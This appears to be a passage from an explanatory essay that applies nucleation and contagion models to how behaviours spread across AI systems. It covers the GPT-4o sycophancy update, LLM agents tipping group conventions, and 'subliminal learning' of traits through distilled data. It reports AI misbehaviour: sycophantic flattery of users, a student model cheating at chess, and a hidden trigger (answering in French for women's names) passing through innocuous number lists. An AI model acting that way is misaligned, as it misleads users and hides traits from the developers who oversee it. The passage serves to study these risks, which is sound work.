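| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 7 | 92% |
| 8 | 99% |

The change is barely visible for two minutes, and then most of it happens in the next five. It starts slowly because the bubbles are few and small, and it slows again near the end because most of the expanding bubble walls run into regions that have already changed.

In a large sample, the time to convert half the volume is proportional to J^(−1/4), where J is the nucleation rate. Multiplying J by 10,000 makes the conversion ten times faster, although it makes the wait for the first bubble 10,000 times shorter. *Cell size distribution in a random tessellation of space* (2008) lists cases where the formula fails, including bubbles that form in non-random places, growth that stops early and a long delay before nucleation begins. The formula also fails in a sample so small that one bubble fills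 it before another forms.

### An update has no front

An update can change every copy of a model without any copy influencing another. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

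According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

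The share of users with the new version might have followed the pattern in the table above, but OpenAI's release schedule would have determined that pattern. Because the company controlled the release, it could reverse the change everywhere within about a day by restoring saved weights.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In nucleation terms, OpenAI had altered the drive, so the cause doesn't look like a chance escape over a barrier either.

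Releasing an update gradually helps only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI had tried this update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

### Agents that win one another over

Agents can also change one another's behaviour one meeting at a time. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) used the same kind of naming game as Flint and colleagues, in which random pairs of agents score points for making the same choice and remember their recent meetings. Here the agents chose letters and were not told that they belonged to a group.

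Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested. The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two letters and added committed agents, which always chose the other letter. The whole group switched if the number of committed agents was above a threshold, and stayed mixed if it was below.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed against the favoured letter | Committed agents needed against the other letter |
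|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The favoured letter is the one groups of that model usually chose when they started with no history. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that supports a threshold of 25%. The zero for Llama 3.1 means that groups abandoned the other letter without any push, so agreement on that letter was past its spinodal.

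These thresholds don't give the size of a critical bubble, which would consist of ordinary agents that had switched and could still switch back. Committed agents never switch back, so they act as a steady drive, like the agents with fixed opinions that De Marzo and colleagues used. The thresholds also depend on how long the experiment lasts. For three of the models, the group had to switch within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. For Llama 3 70B, there were only three runs.

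Timing also depends on group size. Flint and colleagues found that small groups starting without a convention can agree within a few rounds. In medium-sized groups, some runs reach agreement quickly while others stay mixed for a long time. In very large groups that reach agreement, nearly all runs take about the same time.

A test on a small group could also mislead a developer about the outcome in a larger one. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that agreed on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. For another pair, Llama agents preferred one word when asked alone, but groups of six or more tended to agree on the other.

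### Nucleation or contagion?

A behaviour that spreads from agent to agent need not have a critical size. Let R be the average number of agents that each converted agent converts before changing back, while most of the group is still unconverted. An outbreak dies out if R is below 1 and tends to grow from any size if R is above 1, although bad luck can still end it early. If agents convert others and change back at constant rates, such an outbreak dies out with probability 1/R when it starts with one agent. With R = 1.5, it has a 33% chance of taking off if it starts with one agent and a 98% chance if it starts with ten.

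In nucleation, by contrast, a small group of converted agents shrinks on average, no matter how much a large group would benefit from the new state. Korniss and Caraco, in *Spatial Dynamics of Invasion*, show that the same organisms can behave either way. In their model, a resident plant species and an invading one compete for empty sites. Both die at the same rate, but the invader spreads at a rate of 0.8 and the resident at 0.7.

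If every plant can reach every empty site, an invader among established residents produces on average 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, new invaders in its lifetime. Because each invader more than replaces itself, the invasion spreads like a contagion and the invaders eventually take over. On a grid, where each plant can spread only to its four neighbours, small clusters of these invaders usually disappeared. When a site beside a rare invader became empty, it usually had more residents than invaders next to it, and the residents' greater number more than made up for their slower spread. Only clusters above a critical size tended to grow.

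In the well-mixed version, the time until the invader takes over grows only logarithmically as introductions become rarer. On the grid, when a single cluster takes over, introductions that are ten times rarer make the average wait for a successful cluster ten times longer. The waiting times are also memoryless, apart from a fixed delay while the cluster grows. With more frequent introductions or a larger grid, many clusters grow together, and the Kolmogorov–Johnson–Mehl–Avrami formula describes the takeover well.

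Repeated failure followed by rapid success doesn't prove that there is a critical size. Korniss and Caraco cite records showing that only 20% of the 79 bird species people deliberately introduced to New Zealand became established. But a contagion with R = 1.14 would also fail in seven out of eight attempts that start with a single case.

A better test is to convert different numbers of agents, leave them free to change back, and see whether the number of converted agents rises or falls. In a contagion with R above 1, it should rise on average even from a single agent. In nucleation, it should rise if it starts above the critical size and fall if it starts below. In the naming game, an experimenter could run this test by giving some ordinary agents a memory filled with the other letter. The success of one committed Llama agent in a group of 48 does not show which model is right, because that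 agent could keep trying indefinitely.

Another test is to compare ten converted agents placed next to one another with ten scattered through the network. If the flip spreads by contagion, the scattered agents should spread it at least as well, because each has more unconverted neighbours. If there is a critical bubble, the adjacent agents may spread the flip even when the scattered ones fail to. Placement makes no difference in De Marzo and colleagues' fully connected groups, which have a tipping point but no bubble.

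The growth curve can also help distinguish bubble growth from contagion. In a well-mixed population, a contagion doubles at regular intervals while few agents have changed. In the table, by contrast, the converted volume grew about fivefold between minutes 2 and 3 but only threefold between minutes 3 and 4. This comparison works only if agents mix widely, because a contagion confined to neighbours also spreads as a front, and its relative growth slows in the same way.

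Some changes can spread without a group agreeing to them. If agents pass on a harmful message as soon as they read it, the message should spread as a contagion, and the number of new agents each recipient reaches matters more than the size of the first outbreak.

### Network shape, mixed models and separation

The formula for converted volume relies on ordinary space, where the volume within a distance r grows as r³. In a network where each agent has ten contacts with little overlap, a contagion can reach about a thousand agents in three steps and about a million in six. It would spread much faster than a front moves through a solid.

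Long-distance links can slow a change that needs more than one contact to spread. Suppose an agent switches only after two of its ten contacts have switched. In a random network of 10,000 agents, two converted agents share on average 0.01 contacts, so almost no agent is linked to both and the change stops. In a team of 11 agents linked only to each other, all nine of the others are linked to both and switch. Such a change can therefore start in a network of close teams, while long-distance links help a change spread if one contact is enough.

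Separating teams can contain a change even if it takes over every team it enters. If each team has 20 agents and each converted agent has a 3% chance of starting the change in a new team, a converted team converts 0.6 others on average, and an outbreak that starts in one team reaches about 2.5 teams in total. If the chance is 10%, each team converts two others on average, and the change can spread through the whole system. The operator could prevent that by reducing contact between teams, even without making any agent harder to convert.

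Separation also preserves existing differences, as it did for the opposing camps in Cau, Failla and Rossetti's debates. Keeping teams apart may therefore stop a fault from spreading, but it may also stop a correction from reaching the teams that need it.

There is less evidence about groups that combine different models. Both naming-game studies paired agents at random in groups that ran on a single model, and Ashery and colleagues list networks and mixed groups as future work. In a simple contagion, if only half of an agent's contacts run on a model that can catch the behaviour, R falls by half, so an outbreak with R = 1.6 would drop to 0.8 and die out.

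Conformity makes the effect harder to predict. In a group that is half Llama 3 and half Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Llama agents might give up a less favoured letter under very little pressure. Half the group would then be using the new letter, more than twice the share of committed agents that moved Claude groups. But the Claude agents would keep exposing the Llama agents to the old letter, which could prevent the change from starting. Results for each model alone do not show which effect would be stronger.

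### Traits that pass through training data

Models that never exchange messages can still affect one another if developers train one on another's output. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can pass on a trait even when the output seems unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, without the instruction. The student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

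In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a liking for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The theory is that two models with the same starting weights respond similarly to training. Copying the teacher's output then tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved, even if the output is unrelated to the trait.

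This condition now looks too strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. With number lists, this transfer was usually much weaker than transfer between models that shared a base. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

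A shared base mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A liking for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's base. Developers often train smaller models on larger models' probabilities, so traits could spread this way in practice.

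The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of answers when given the same system prompt as during fine-tuning, but in only 13% when given none. The original model named them in 9%. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after fine-tuning all the weights of a much smaller model, so an adapter is not always necessary.

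Traits more worrying than a favourite animal can pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in a computer chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Searching the training data for French words or chess would not have revealed either trait.

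Whether a trait could spread indefinitely depends on how much of it survives each round of training. The chess teacher cheated in every game, and its students acquired about 53% of the difference between the teacher and the original model. If each generation passed on half of the effect, only about 6% would remain after four generations. But one teacher can supply data for many students, so the number of affected models could rise even as the trait weakened in each. Developers could measure this by training a chain of models, each on the previous model's output. If the trait settled at a steady level instead of fading, it could keep spreading for as long as they reused the output.
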